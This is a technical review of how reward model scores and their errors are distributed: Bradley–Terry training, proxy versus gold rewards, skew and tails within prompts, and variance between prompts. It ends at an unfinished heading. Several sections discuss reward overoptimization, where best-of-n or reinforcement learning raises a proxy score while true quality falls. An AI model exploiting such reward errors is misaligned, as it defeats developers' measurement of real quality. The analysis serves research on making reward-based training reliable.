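# Empirical distributions of reward model scores and errors in language model outputs

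## Reward scores, errors and the assumptions made about them

A reward model is a neural network that takes a prompt and a response and returns a score, a single number used as a proxy for the response's quality. Developers use these scores to train language models to produce higher-scoring responses, and to select the best of several responses to one prompt. The standard training method is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which people compare pairs of responses, a reward model learns to predict their choices, and a training algorithm adjusts the language model towards higher predicted reward.

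A reward model's score is an estimate of quality, too high for some responses and too low for others. Selecting for high scores therefore picks overrated responses along with good ones. How many it picks depends on how the scores and their errors are distributed, particularly among the highest-scoring responses. Mathematical accounts of reward optimization usually assume a convenient distribution, most often a Gaussian, and errors unrelated to quality. Anyone with a reward model can check the distribution of scores by scoring a few thousand responses, but checking the errors also requires an independent measure of quality.

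### Training on pairwise preferences

The usual training data are comparisons: a prompt, two responses, and a record of which one a person preferred. The Bradley–Terry model, a formula that statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952, turns scores into probabilities of preference. If response A has score a and response B has score b, the probability that a judge prefers A is

P(A over B) = e^a / (e^a + e^b) = 1 / (1 + e^−(a−b)).

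A lead of 1 gives A a 73% chance of winning the comparison, and a lead of 3 gives it 95%.

In *Reward Modeling*, a chapter of his textbook on RLHF, Lambert describes building a reward model by adding a small linear layer to a language model. The layer converts the network's final internal state into a single number. The network scores both responses in a pair this way. The loss for the pair is the negative logarithm of the probability that the formula assigns to the person's choice. It is 0.31 if the preferred response scores 1 point higher than the other, and 1.31 if it scores 1 point lower. Training lowers the average loss over all the comparisons. According to Lambert, this is still the most common type of reward model.

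The formula depends only on the difference a − b, so scores of 2 and 1 imply a 73% preference, and so do scores of 102 and 101. Both responses in a comparison answer the same prompt, so the arbitrary constant can be different for every prompt. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) includes a lemma that two reward functions imply the same preferences if they differ only by a function f(x) of the prompt x. A score of 4 on a cookery question and 1 on a physics question do not show that the cookery answer is better. Developers often shift the scores so that they average zero over a dataset, but this changes every score by the same amount, so the arbitrary differences between prompts remain.

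This is why the distribution of scores over many responses to one prompt (the within-prompt distribution) differs from the distribution over responses to many prompts (the pooled distribution). Suppose the scores for two prompts have the same bell-shaped distribution, except that one is centered 6 points higher. The pooled histogram has two humps, but they don't reflect the quality of the answers.

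The Bradley–Terry formula also contains an assumption about noise in the preference labels. *Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* (2026) derives the formula by treating the difference between two scores as a random quantity with a logistic distribution, a bell-like curve whose tails fall exponentially. This randomness represents variation in the labels, since the same pair of responses can get different verdicts on different occasions. The logistic assumption does not determine the distribution of a finished reward model's errors, which are the amounts by which it overrates or underrates each response.

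### A large model in place of the human

Measuring the error requires some measure of true quality, and human judgments are expensive to collect in the numbers needed. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) at OpenAI used a reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of human judges. This model scored pairs of responses from a language model, and the researchers always marked the higher-scoring response as preferred. They made 100,000 such comparisons, set aside 10% for validation, and trained smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on the rest.

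The proxy reward U is the smaller model's score, which is the one that gets optimized. The gold reward V is the large model's score. The error X is U − V, once both are on a common scale. *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (2023) explains that human preferences are too complex for a network of finite capacity to capture, and that using a gold model much larger than its proxies imitates this.

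Reward model scores have arbitrary offsets, so they need adjusting to put them on a common scale. Gao and colleagues shifted each reward model so that the initial language model's responses averaged zero, and scaled the gold reward to a variance of 1. They then rescaled each proxy on a validation set whose labels reflected the gold model's degree of confidence, because labels that always favour the higher score don't show how large the difference was. A single shift of this kind doesn't remove offsets specific to individual prompts, so those offsets end up in X.

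The base policy is the language model before any optimization. Gao and colleagues optimized it by reinforcement learning and by best-of-n, which means sampling n responses to a prompt and keeping the one with the highest proxy reward. They used the KL divergence to measure how far each method moves the model from the base policy. The KL divergence is the average of log(p/q) over responses sampled from the optimized policy, where p is the probability that the optimized policy gives a response and q is the probability that the base policy gives it. For best-of-n they used the formula log n − (n − 1)/n, which gives 5.9 nats (the unit for natural logarithms) when n is 1,000 and 10 nats when n is 60,000, their largest run.

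As optimization increased, the proxy reward kept rising while the gold reward rose at first and then fell, which is called overoptimization. One sample question, "What is full of holes but still holds water?", suggests how this happens. Best-of-10 with a 12-million-parameter proxy returned "A sponge", with a proxy score of 0.23 and a gold score of 0.48. Best-of-100 returned a sentence about tornadoes, with a proxy score of 0.90 and a gold score of −0.34. If the two scores are on one scale, the error went from −0.25 to 1.23. At best-of-30,000, however, the gold score for this question was back up to 0.55. The steady rise and fall in gold reward appears only in averages over many prompts.

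Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) repeated this design in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, with a 70-billion-parameter gold model, proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters, and 8,192 responses to each of 128 test prompts. When answers are either right or wrong, a correctness check can replace the gold model, and V is then 1 or 0. Gao and colleagues acknowledge that experiments with a gold model do not capture any mismatch between the labels and what people actually want.

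### Skewness, kurtosis and tails

Four statistical terms recur in the measurements.

Skewness measures a distribution's asymmetry. It is the average of the cubed deviations from the mean, with each deviation measured in standard deviations. Four responses that score 0 and one that scores 5 have a mean of 1, a standard deviation of 2 and a skewness of 1.5, which is positive because the longer tail is on the right. Four responses that score 5 and one that scores 0 have a skewness of −1.5. A Gaussian has a skewness of zero.

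Excess kurtosis measures the weight of the tails. It is calculated like skewness, but with fourth powers instead of cubes, and then subtracting 3, the value for a Gaussian. Eight responses at 0, one at −3 and one at 3 have an excess kurtosis of 2, because the variation comes from two rare, distant values. Five at −1 and five at 1 have an excess kurtosis of −2. Skewness and excess kurtosis each reduce the whole distribution to one number, so both can be zero even when the distribution is not Gaussian.

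Aouad and colleagues construct a Q–Q plot by standardizing the n scores for one prompt, sorting them, and plotting the i-th smallest against the (i − ½)/n quantile of a standard Gaussian. Gaussian scores fall roughly on the diagonal. With 8,192 responses, the Gaussian quantile for the top score is about 3.84. If the top score is instead 5 standard deviations above the mean, the last point sits well above the diagonal, and the upper tail is longer than a Gaussian's.

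A tail is light if the probability of exceeding x falls at least exponentially fast as x grows, and heavy if it falls more slowly than every exponential. For example, if the probability of exceeding x is e^−x, the tail is light, and the probability falls by a factor of about 22,000 between x = 10 and x = 20. If the probability is 1/x³, the tail is heavy, and the probability falls by a factor of only 8 over the same interval, as it does whenever x doubles. No reward model can have a heavy tail in the strict sense, because a limited context window allows only a finite number of inputs, so there is a largest score. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) acknowledges this and uses a practical definition, in which a reward is heavy-tailed if it reaches large enough values and a heavy-tailed distribution describes it well over the range it covers.

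### Three assumptions and the results that rest on them

Theoretical work on reward optimization relies on some combination of three assumptions: rewards or errors are Gaussian, their tails are light, and U = V + X, where X is independent of V and has constant variance.

Aouad and colleagues assume that the gold rewards of possible responses are independent draws from one Gaussian with standard deviation σ, and use its shape to bound how much optimization can improve quality. For a gold reward V with mean μ, the average of e^(t(V−μ)) is then e^(t²σ²/2) for every t. A standard inequality between averages and KL divergence limits the gain in gold reward at a divergence of K nats to K/t + tσ²/2. Choosing t to minimize this limit gives σ√(2K), so 2 nats allow a gain of at most 2 standard deviations and 8 nats at most 4. A second limit, from the number of comparisons in the training data, has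 the same square-root form. These upper bounds would hold for any distribution whose exponential average is no larger than the Gaussian one. The matching lower bound, which shows that a policy can come close to the limit, uses the rate at which the maximum of many Gaussian draws grows.

Kwa and colleagues show that light tails are enough for a weaker guarantee. If a reward is light-tailed under the base policy, a policy within a fixed KL divergence of it can raise the mean reward only by a limited amount, which shrinks to zero as the divergence does. Developers who penalize KL divergence to limit the damage from a faulty reward model rely on a guarantee like this, which fails when the tails are heavy.

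*Whether or Where?* (Gui, Shao and colleagues, 2026) models the proxy score as a bounded gold reward V plus an independent error whose density is log-concave, meaning that the logarithm of the density never curves upward. Gaussian and Laplace distributions both meet this condition, although the Laplace has exponential tails. Under these assumptions, the mean gold reward never falls as the proxy score rises, and best-of-n never gets worse as n grows, whatever the distribution of V. For Gaussian error, the mean gold reward cannot fall because its slope against the proxy score equals the variance of V among responses with that score divided by the error variance, and this ratio cannot be negative.

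Much depends on the assumption that the error is independent of quality, V. Gui and colleagues use heteroscedastic error, which is Gaussian at each level of quality but has a variance that depends on V. As n grows, best-of-n then converges on the level of quality with the noisiest scores. If the noisiest responses are bad ones, the result is worse than picking a response at random. In their simulations with noise concentrated on poor responses, four of six settings had a statistically supported fall in gold reward.

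Kwa and colleagues give a similar example. Let the gold reward V be standard normal, and let the error X have variance 4 when V lies between −1 and 1 and be zero otherwise. The proxy is right on average at every level of quality. But nearly all very high scores come from responses with V between −1 and 1, so the average gold reward of high-scoring responses stays bounded however strict the selection. Kwa and colleagues put its limit at 0. The correct value appears to be 1, because better responses within that range are still more likely to get a high score, but the example supports the same conclusion about independence.

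### What the assumptions predict together

Take V standard normal and X normal with mean 0 and variance s², independent of V. Then U has variance 1 + s², and its covariance with V is 1, because X contributes nothing to it. For jointly normal variables the mean of one given the other is a straight line whose slope is the covariance divided by the variance, so

mean of V given U = u is u / (1 + s²).

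Gao and colleagues prove a more general form of this formula, with arbitrary means and variances. When error and quality have equal variance (s² = 1), a response with a proxy score of 3 averages a gold reward of 1.5 and an error of 1.5. When s² is 0.25, its average gold reward is 2.4.

Combined with the expected maximum of n Gaussian draws, the formula gives a forecast for best-of-n. For s² = 1:

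| n | KL divergence (nats) | Mean proxy reward | Mean gold reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.40 | 2.18 | 1.09 |
| 100 | 3.62 | 3.55 | 1.77 |
| 1,000 | 5.91 | 4.58 | 2.29 |

The proxy overestimates the gold reward, and the gap grows with n. Gao and colleagues call this regressional Goodhart, after Goodhart's law that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. But gold reward still rises in every row, and it would keep rising as n increases for any finite s².

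They observed a fall, so at least one assumption must have failed in their experiment. Gui and colleagues showed that a skewed or two-humped V cannot produce the fall by itself, as long as V is bounded and the error X is log-concave and independent of V. The failed assumption must therefore concern the shape of X or its relation to V.

The shape of the distribution of the error X can make gold reward V fall as the score U = V + X rises, even without heavy tails. Suppose V is either 0 or 4, and X is, independently, either 0 or 5. Both variables are bounded, but a response with U = 4 has V = 4, while a response with U = 5 has V = 0.

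The researchers disagree about the most likely cause of the fall in gold reward, and the fall alone is not enough to determine which explanation is right. Gao and colleagues expected the main cause to be that optimization moves responses outside the range on which the proxy was trained, where its score is less closely linked to quality. Kwa and colleagues, who found light-tailed scores in the open reward models they tested, attribute the fall to dependence between error and quality. They acknowledge that OpenAI's reward models might instead have had heavy-tailed errors while the open ones do not.

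### Scores, errors and their joint distribution

Much confusion comes from treating evidence about U as evidence about X, or evidence about X as evidence about how X and V vary together.

The distribution of U is the easiest to measure, since it requires only a reward model and a supply of responses, but its shape is compatible with a proxy of almost any quality. For example, standard normal scores for a prompt could come from a perfect proxy, with V = U and no error; from a proxy that is half noise, with V and X independent and each of variance ½; or from a proxy that ranks responses backwards, with V = −U and X = 2U.

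If the error X is independent of the gold reward V, light tails in their sum U are evidence that X is also light-tailed. A huge X would usually coincide with an ordinary V and produce a huge U, so a heavy-tailed X would give U a heavy tail. Without independence, a very large error can coincide with a very low gold reward and the two can cancel, so U can be light-tailed even when X and V are both heavy-tailed. Kwa and colleagues note this possibility but consider it unusual and do not expect it in practice. Inferring the tail of X from the tail of U therefore depends on an assumption that cannot be tested with the histogram of U.

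The separate distributions of X and V do not determine how gold reward changes with proxy score. Suppose X and V are both Gaussian, with variances 4 and 1. If they are independent, each extra point of proxy score is associated with an average gold reward 0.2 points higher. If they are jointly Gaussian with a correlation of −0.9, each extra point is associated with an average gold reward 0.57 points lower. Estimating this relation requires proxy and gold scores for the same responses, with enough responses near the top of the range to make the estimate reliable there.

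How much of the joint distribution matters depends on the optimization method. Best-of-n uses only the order of the scores, so replacing every score with its exponential turns a Gaussian distribution into a heavy-tailed one without changing which responses are selected. Gui and colleagues show that the gold reward of best-of-n, for every n, follows from the rank calibration curve, the mean gold reward at each within-prompt quantile of proxy score. Reinforcement learning with a KL penalty also depends on the values of the scores. As Rafailov and colleagues explain, the ideal policy under such a penalty multiplies the base policy's probability of each response by e^(U/β), up to a normalizing constant, where U is the response's score and β is the strength of the penalty. Stretching the upper tail of U therefore changes which responses the trained model produces.

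## The shape of scores for a single prompt

If the scores for one prompt were Gaussian, a histogram of the scores of many responses would have a single symmetric hump. Aouad and colleagues checked for this shape because their theory assumes it. Three other papers plot scores for single prompts while developing ways to sample many responses and choose among them: *Sample, Don't Search* (Faria and Smith, 2025), *AdaBoN* (Raman, Asi and Kale, 2026) and *BEACON* (Wan, Xu and colleagues, 2025). Some of the distributions in these three papers are close to Gaussian, but others have a long left tail or two humps.

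| Study | Base policy | Reward model | Prompts and responses | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aouad and colleagues | Qwen3-4B-Instruct | Llama-3.3-Nemotron-70B-Reward | 4 varied prompts, 8,192 responses each | Skewness between −0.75 and −0.22 |
| Faria and Smith | TÜLU3-8B-SFT | TÜLU3-8B-RM | 9 grade-school math problems (GSM8K), 1,024 responses each | Two humps, fitted with two Gaussians |
| Raman and colleagues | Mistral-7B, Gemma-7B, Llama-3-8B, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | RM-Mistral-7B, FsfairX, ArmoRM | All prompts in AlpacaEval, a set of general instructions | Skewness depends on the pair of models; mostly negative for Qwen with ArmoRM |
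| Wan and colleagues | Not specified for the plots | Nemotron | Two example prompts | One roughly normal; one with a few stray low scores |

### Left skew, double humps and stray low scores

Aouad and colleagues chose their four prompts by topic and question number, without looking at the scores. The prompts concern a scripting tool, a modal-logic agent, topics for motivational stories and questions for a railway recruitment exam. All four distributions of gold reward V had negative skewness. The motivational-story prompt had the strongest skew, −0.75, and an excess kurtosis of 1.19. Sampling noise cannot explain the skew. The skewness of 8,192 Gaussian draws has a standard error of √(6/8,192), or about 0.027, so even the weakest skew, −0.22, is 8 standard errors from zero. Four prompts are too few to establish how common left skew is, but they are enough to show that scores are not exactly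 Gaussian for all prompts.

Faria and Smith consistently found two humps, with different means and variances, in the scores from all three reward models they used. Their evidence is a set of plots for nine randomly chosen prompts, each showing a histogram with a fitted mixture of two Gaussians drawn over it. Such a mixture has five adjustable parameters, compared with two for a single Gaussian, so it can also fit a skewed histogram with only one hump. They did not compare the mixture with a single skewed distribution.

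Raman and colleagues calculated the skewness of each prompt's scores for 12 pairs of language model and reward model. When Qwen wrote the responses and ArmoRM scored them, the vast majority of prompts had left-skewed scores. Qwen's scores from the other two reward models were much less left-skewed. For the other three language models, changing the reward model made little difference. So neither Qwen nor ArmoRM alone explains the skew. Perhaps ArmoRM's scores level off near the top of their range, and only Qwen's responses are good enough to get there. Qwen was the only instruction-tuned model of the four, which fits this explanation, but Raman and colleagues did not test it.

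The skew reduced the benefit of the paper's method, which scores 90 responses per prompt to estimate each prompt's score distribution, then uses the remaining samples on the prompts where it predicts the largest gain. When scores cluster near the top, an extra response rarely improves much on the best so far. For Qwen with ArmoRM, the method beat an even split of the samples in a median of 54% of trials, compared with 60% and 62% for Qwen with the other two reward models.

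Raman and colleagues also fitted the exploratory scores with a Gaussian or a skew-normal, a one-humped curve with adjustable asymmetry. In most settings, the method allocated samples less well with either curve than with a kernel density estimate, which adds up small Gaussian bumps centered on the observed scores and can follow any smooth shape. This is indirect evidence that the simpler curves miss something, because the comparison didn't measure how well each curve fitted the scores.

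Wan and colleagues assume that a prompt's scores are Gaussian when deciding how many responses to sample. They judged the fit by eye. They present one prompt with roughly Gaussian scores as typical, and another, where most responses score high and a few score far lower, as an occasional case.

A few stray scores can badly distort a fitted Gaussian. Suppose 19 responses have scores with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and a twentieth scores −8. A Gaussian fitted to all 20 has a standard deviation of about 2 and predicts an average best-of-1,000 score of 6.1, compared with 3.2 for one fitted to the first 19. To limit this problem, Wan and colleagues replace any score below the predicted 1st percentile with the running mean when they update their estimate.

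### Possible causes

The two humps on GSM8K might correspond to correct and incorrect answers. Wan and colleagues found partial support for this when they pooled responses to many prompts. Scores were roughly normal within each group, with a higher mean for the correct answers. But pooled scores also reflect differences between prompts, so we can't tell from them what makes up each hump for a single prompt. Faria and Smith did not mark which responses in their histograms were correct.

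The benchmark results are evidence against a clean split between the scores of correct and incorrect responses. The same reward model scored 1,024 responses per problem, sampled from the same language model. The highest-scoring response was correct on 74.3% of GSM8K problems, while the most common answer was correct on 86.3%. So on at least 12% of problems, the most common answer was right but the highest-scoring response was wrong.

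A fairly accurate reward model can still produce a histogram with one hump. If correct and wrong answers are equally common, and both have Gaussian scores with the same standard deviation, the histogram has two humps only when the means are more than 2 standard deviations apart. At exactly 2, it has one hump, even though a random correct answer outscores a random wrong one 92% of the time.

Faria and Smith point out that the hump with the larger variance dominates the upper tail, even if its mean is lower. Suppose scores are normally distributed within each hump, with half the responses in a hump with mean 3 and standard deviation 1, and the other half in one with mean 0 and standard deviation 2. The two humps contribute equally to the scores above 6, because 6 is 3 standard deviations above both means. Above 8, 99% of the responses come from the hump with the lower mean. If that hump held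 the wrong answers, best-of-n would almost always select a wrong answer once n was large enough.

Left skew without a second hump could come from a small cluster of failed responses, such as ones that ramble or break off halfway. Suppose a fraction f of responses fail and score d points lower on average, and the scores within each group are Gaussian with standard deviation 1. Then

skewness = −f(1 − f)(1 − 2f)d³ / (1 + f(1 − f)d²)^(3/2).

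With f = 7.5% and d = 2.95, the skewness is −0.75 and the excess kurtosis is 1.19, the same values that Aouad and colleagues found for motivational stories. This mixture has one peak and a thicker left side. Some failures are plausible because Aouad and colleagues did not exclude unlikely tokens when sampling and limited responses to 1,024 tokens, which could cut off long answers.

However, a model with two adjustable parameters can easily match two measurements. A lognormal distribution flipped left to right, with a skewness of −0.75, has an excess kurtosis of 1.02, which is fairly close to the measured value, and it has no separate group of failures. Choosing between these explanations would require reading the low-scoring responses.

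The preference loss does not require scores to form two humps, although Faria and Smith suspect that it creates them because Bradley–Terry training separates responses into a preferred cluster and a rejected one. A response can win one comparison and lose the next. If people's choices follow the Bradley–Terry formula, a sufficiently flexible model with enough data minimizes its average loss when its score differences equal the true ones. In that case, if the true scores have one hump, the learned scores do too.

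Scores are more likely to form two clusters when every training pair contains a correct answer and a wrong one. Faria and Smith used the known answers to choose the training pairs for one of their reward models. If the labels never conflict, the loss keeps falling as the gap between the two groups grows, from 0.049 at a gap of 3 points to 0.007 at a gap of 5. The clusters would then come from the choice of pairs as much as from the loss. Researchers could test this by training two reward models with the same loss, one on right-versus-wrong pairs and the other on pairs whose answers differ by degrees.

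The last proposed cause is the central limit theorem, under which a sum of many independent random terms is roughly Gaussian as long as a few terms don't dominate it. Faria and Smith use it to explain why each hump looks Gaussian, since a neural network's output is a sum of billions of random variables. Wan and colleagues also cite it to defend their Gaussian assumption.

The central limit theorem does not apply to a trained network merely because the network adds up many terms. The weights are fixed after training, so for a given prompt the only randomness is in which response the language model produces, and every term depends on that one response. Suppose the final layer adds 4,000 terms, each equal to 1 when the response is correct and −1 when it is wrong. The total is always 4,000 or −4,000, so its distribution is far from Gaussian. Real terms are less closely aligned, but a Gaussian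 approximation still needs evidence that they depend on each other only weakly. Collecting more responses shows the shape of the distribution more accurately but does not make it more Gaussian.

### Sampled responses and single tokens

All these histograms contain responses that a language model produced. In *Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens*, Christian, Kirk and colleagues (2025) instead used ten open reward models to score every token in each model's vocabulary as a response to the prompt "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" Tokens are the words, word fragments and symbols from which language models build text. Llama 3's vocabulary has about 128,000 tokens and Gemma's has about 256,000, including emoji, pieces of computer code and different kinds of blank space.

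Here the asymmetry was reversed, with scores differing more among high-scoring tokens than among low-scoring ones. For the smallest of the ten reward models, the 21 tokens from "LOVE" (4.56) to "miracle" (3.86) span 0.70 points, while 21 tokens near the bottom, mostly slurs and words for violence, span only 0.38 points, from −9.25 to −9.63. This pattern is typical of positive skew, although the spacing at the two ends does not determine the skewness of the whole distribution.

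The choice of responses alone could explain a reversal in the direction of skew. Nearly all tokens are bad answers to this question, and each counts once, however unlikely a language model would be to produce it. A capable language model, however, mostly gives reasonable answers, with occasional failures. Suppose a reward model gives good answers an average score of 3 and bad ones an average of 0, with a standard deviation of 1 in each group. The same reward model's scores would then have a skewness of −0.80 if 90% of the responses are good and +0.80 if 10% are.

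Best-of-n draws its candidates from the base policy, so the relevant score distribution is the one under that policy. Reinforcement learning changes the mix of responses during training. Faria and Smith derive how a mixture of Gaussians changes under the ideal policy for a KL penalty of strength β. The mean of a component with mean μ and variance σ² rises by σ²/β, and its weight is multiplied by e^(μ/β + σ²/(2β²)) before the weights are rescaled to sum to 1.

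For example, if two equally common components have means 0 and 3, each with variance 1, and β = 1, optimization raises the upper component's share from 50% to 95% and changes the skewness from 0 to −0.66. An optimized model's scores can therefore be left-skewed even when the base policy's scores are symmetric.

### Changing the shape without changing the choice

Skewness also depends on the scale of the scores. Here are five responses, A to E, with their original scores and two transformations:

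| Score | A | B | C | D | E | Skewness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| u | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 0 |
| √u | 0 | 1 | 1.41 | 1.73 | 2 | −0.75 |
| 2^u | 1 | 2 | 4 | 8 | 16 | 0.89 |

Both transformations are strictly increasing, so they preserve the order of the responses. Best-of-n therefore picks the same response from any set of candidates, whichever row it uses. For example, it picks D from A, C and D.

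According to Faria and Smith, when no two responses have the same score, best-of-n multiplies the base policy's probability of a response by nq^(n−1), where q is the fraction of responses that score no higher. For best-of-10, this factor is 0.02 for a response at the median and 9.1 for one at the 99th percentile. The factor depends on the score only through q, which does not change under a strictly increasing transformation of the scores.

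Replacing each score with the Gaussian quantile at the same q makes any continuous distribution Gaussian, even one with two humps. A skewed histogram of U therefore doesn't rule out a Gaussian model of best-of-n selection. But if U = V + X with independent error X on the original scale, that relation generally fails after the transformation.

Raman and colleagues compared methods by how often one beat the other, because they consider the exact values of reward scores often meaningless and only the comparisons meaningful. Under the Bradley–Terry formula, however, the difference between two scores determines the probability that one response beats the other. The probability that E beats D is 73% in the first row of the table, 57% in the second, and more than 99.9% in the third. At most one of these scales can match the judges' choices, and skewness measured on that scale partly reflects the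 strength of their preferences. KL-penalized reinforcement learning would also produce different models from the three rows of scores.

### Scores with few possible values

All four within-prompt studies measured reward models that return real numbers. Developers also use coarser scores, such as a grade from 1 to 10 from a language model judge, the number of rubric requirements that a response meets, or a 0 or 1 from a correctness check.

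Even real-valued scores can come in discrete steps. In the single-token results of Christian and colleagues, scores near −9 differ by multiples of 1/16, and scores just above 4 by multiples of 1/32. This matches the spacing of bfloat16, a 16-bit number format common in machine learning. The 21 low-scoring tokens have only seven different scores, so best-of-n selection among them would often result in a tie.

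When each response scores 0 or 1, the average score determines the whole distribution, so reporting the skewness as well adds no information. If a fraction p of responses succeed, the skewness is (1 − 2p)/√(p(1 − p)), which is −4.1 when 95% succeed and 4.1 when 5% do.

Fitting a Gaussian to bounded scores can also predict impossible results. Suppose a judge's grades on a 10-point scale average 8, with a standard deviation of 1.2. The fitted Gaussian predicts an average best-of-100 grade of 11. Responses can also tie for the top grade. If 20% of responses get a 10 and the selection rule breaks ties at random, a few dozen samples almost always include a 10, and further sampling changes very little. The KL divergence from the base policy levels off at log 5, or 1.6 nats, whereas the usual formula, which assumes no ties, gives 3.6 nats at n = 100.

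A Gaussian can still describe an unobserved quality of each response, with the judge's grade depending on how many thresholds that quality passes. A 5% success rate on a 0-or-1 check then puts the threshold 1.64 standard deviations above the mean. But if each threshold can be adjusted separately, this model can reproduce any set of grade frequencies for one prompt, so a single histogram cannot test it. With enough grades, the model becomes testable if the thresholds must be the same for many prompts.

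Totals from a long rubric can also look Gaussian. If a response passes each of 20 items independently with probability 0.8, the totals have a skewness of −0.34. But if 5% of responses fail every item and the rest behave as before, the items are no longer independent across responses, and the skewness becomes −2.9. Averaging many grades for the same response also tends to produce a Gaussian if the judge's errors are independent between attempts. That Gaussian describes the judge's inconsistency about one response, not how quality varies between responses.

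Raman and colleagues warn that their density estimate may not work for discrete reward models. Wan and colleagues drop the Gaussian for 0-or-1 scores and estimate the success rate directly. They start with a prior equivalent to *a* successes and *b* failures. After *s* observed successes and *f* failures, the estimated chance that the next response succeeds is (*a* + *s*)/(*a* + *b* + *s* + *f*). With *a* = *b* = 1, three failures in a row lower this estimate from 50% to 20%. Sampling stops when another attempt is no longer worthwhile, or at the first success, because no later response can score higher.

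## How the distribution changes between prompts

A reward model's scores can average 4 for one prompt and −2 for the next, with three times the spread. Viswanathan, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Discretizing Reward Models*, describe such differences with a short formula. For a response to prompt x with proxy score U and gold reward V,

U = s_x V + d_x + noise.

The offset d_x is the same for every response to the prompt. The scale s_x is the number of points by which the score rises when quality rises by 1, so it measures the reward model's sensitivity. The noise differs from response to response. If it has mean zero and variance τ_x², and is independent of V, then the scores for the prompt have

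mean = s_x × (mean of V) + d_x

variance = s_x² × (variance of V) + τ_x².

One prompt can have a higher mean score than another because its responses are better or because its offset is higher. Its scores can also vary more because its responses vary more in quality, because the reward model is more sensitive to quality on that prompt, or because the noise is larger. Symmetric noise also makes the scores less skewed. If V has a skewness of −1 and noise contributes half the variance of the scores, the scores have a skewness of only −0.35.

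### Offset, quality and sensitivity

The Bradley–Terry loss leaves the offset undetermined, but it constrains the scale by penalizing score differences of the wrong size. But the scale reflects how much judges agree as well as how much quality differs. The correct score difference is 0.41 if 60% of judges prefer one poem to another, and 4.6 if 99% prefer a right arithmetic answer to a wrong one.

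The actual quality of outputs also varies more on some prompts than on others. A capable language model answers an easy question correctly nearly every time, while its attempts at a hard proof range from complete to worthless.

A histogram of scores cannot separate sensitivity from variation in quality. Without noise, U has a standard deviation of 2 if V has a standard deviation of 2 and the scale is 1, but also if V has a standard deviation of 1 and the scale is 2. Separating the two requires gold rewards that are comparable across prompts. The slope of a line fitted to U against V for each prompt is then an estimate of s_x.

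If U = s_x V + d_x + noise, then the error X = U − V equals (s_x − 1)V + d_x + noise. The error therefore depends on quality V on every prompt where s_x is not 1, even if the noise does not. Rescaling each prompt separately would remove this dependence, but a single rescaling for the whole dataset would not.

### How much of the variance lies between prompts

*Poolwise* (Modrzejewski and Radzikowski, 2026) measured the share of score variance that lies between prompts. A share of 0 means that the prompt gives no information about the score, and a share of 1 means that all responses to a prompt get the same score. The paper estimated this share with an intraclass correlation, roughly the correlation between the scores of two responses to the same prompt. The estimate can fall slightly below zero by chance.

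They used two public datasets in which people had rated responses for helpfulness from 0 to 4:

| Dataset | Prompts and responses | Share in human ratings | Share in model scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| HelpSteer2 | 519 prompts, 2 responses each | −0.01 | 0.34 to 0.64 (6 reward models) |
| HelpSteer | 378 prompts, 4 responses each | 0.26 | 0.45 to 0.65 (18 reward models and language model judges) |

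A third to two thirds of the variance in a typical pooled histogram comes from differences between prompts. The share could be different for large samples from one base policy, which these responses are not. The share also depends on the scale of the scores. When Modrzejewski and Radzikowski replaced the HelpSteer2 scores with their ranks, the share for the reward model ArmoRM rose from 0.51 to 0.61.

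Part of the gap between the reward models and the human raters may not be error. Only one person rated each HelpSteer response, and inconsistent ratings lower the measured share. Correcting for this raises the human share from 0.26 to between 0.32 and 0.55, depending on how reliable the raters were. On HelpSteer2, raters may have judged each response relative to the other one, or to what the prompt made possible, which would hide differences between prompts.

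Some of the clustering comes from the responses rather than the prompts. Modrzejewski and Radzikowski replaced every prompt with the same generic instruction and scored the responses again. On HelpSteer2, the six reward models still had between-prompt shares of 0.44 to 0.59. Responses to the same prompt share a subject and often a format, which seems to be enough to give them similar scores. Adjusting for length lowered the shares by at most 0.05, so length explains little of the clustering.

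With the generic instruction, however, the differences between prompts no longer matched human judgments. On HelpSteer, the correlation between a prompt's mean score and its mean human rating fell from 0.40–0.58 with the original prompts to between −0.03 and 0.15.

### Arbitrary in theory, informative in practice

Modrzejewski and Radzikowski selected the top 30% of all HelpSteer responses, first by raw score and then after subtracting each prompt's average score on 12 separately generated responses. The subtraction made the selection worse for all six reward models, by 0.07 to 0.33 rating points. This suggests that prompt means are not mostly arbitrary offsets, because subtracting such offsets should make scores easier to compare across prompts.

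Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-8B had the largest drop. The responses it selected had an average rating of 3.27 with raw scores and 2.94 after subtracting each prompt's mean score, compared with 2.83 for random selection. The subtraction removed about three quarters of the model's advantage over random selection without changing the order of the responses to each prompt. The prompt means must therefore contain information about quality, even though the training loss does not constrain them.

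Hasanaliyev, Alberti and colleagues (2026), in *Expected Reward Prediction, with Applications to Model Routing*, found that a prompt's mean score can be partly predicted from the prompt alone. They sampled 32 responses to each of 4,000 prompts from five language models and calculated each prompt's mean score under three Bradley–Terry reward models. They then trained a linear model to predict that mean from a numerical representation of the prompt. For the reward model OpenAssistant-RM, the predictions explained 46% to 59% of the variance in mean scores on new prompts, depending on which language model wrote the responses.

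Part of this predictability comes from differences between subjects. Within mathematics, the predictions explained only 19% to 34% of the variance. The mean could also be predictable because of a constant offset, for example if a reward model gave every coding response an extra 2 points.

Hasanaliyev and colleagues avoided this problem by using the predictions to choose which language model should answer each prompt. Any offset cancels in this comparison because the models answer the same prompt. This worked better than choosing the model with the best average score in the prompt's category, so the predictions captured some differences in how well each model handles particular prompts.

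They speculate that reward models learn a common scale because the training data contain many prompts with only a few responses each. One scale may be easier to learn than thousands of separate ones for a network that has to generalize across prompts.

Developers can also train the prompt means directly by using the squared difference between the score and a human rating as the loss, which penalizes a wrong offset. Modrzejewski and Radzikowski trained two versions of a 1.7-billion-parameter model on HelpSteer, one with this loss and one with the part that depends on the prompt's mean removed. The second version was slightly better at ranking responses to the same prompt, with an accuracy of 76.1% compared with 75.3%. But it was worse at selecting responses across prompts, which this accuracy does not measure. The top 30% it selected had ratings 0.12 points lower on average.

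### Why pooled histograms mislead

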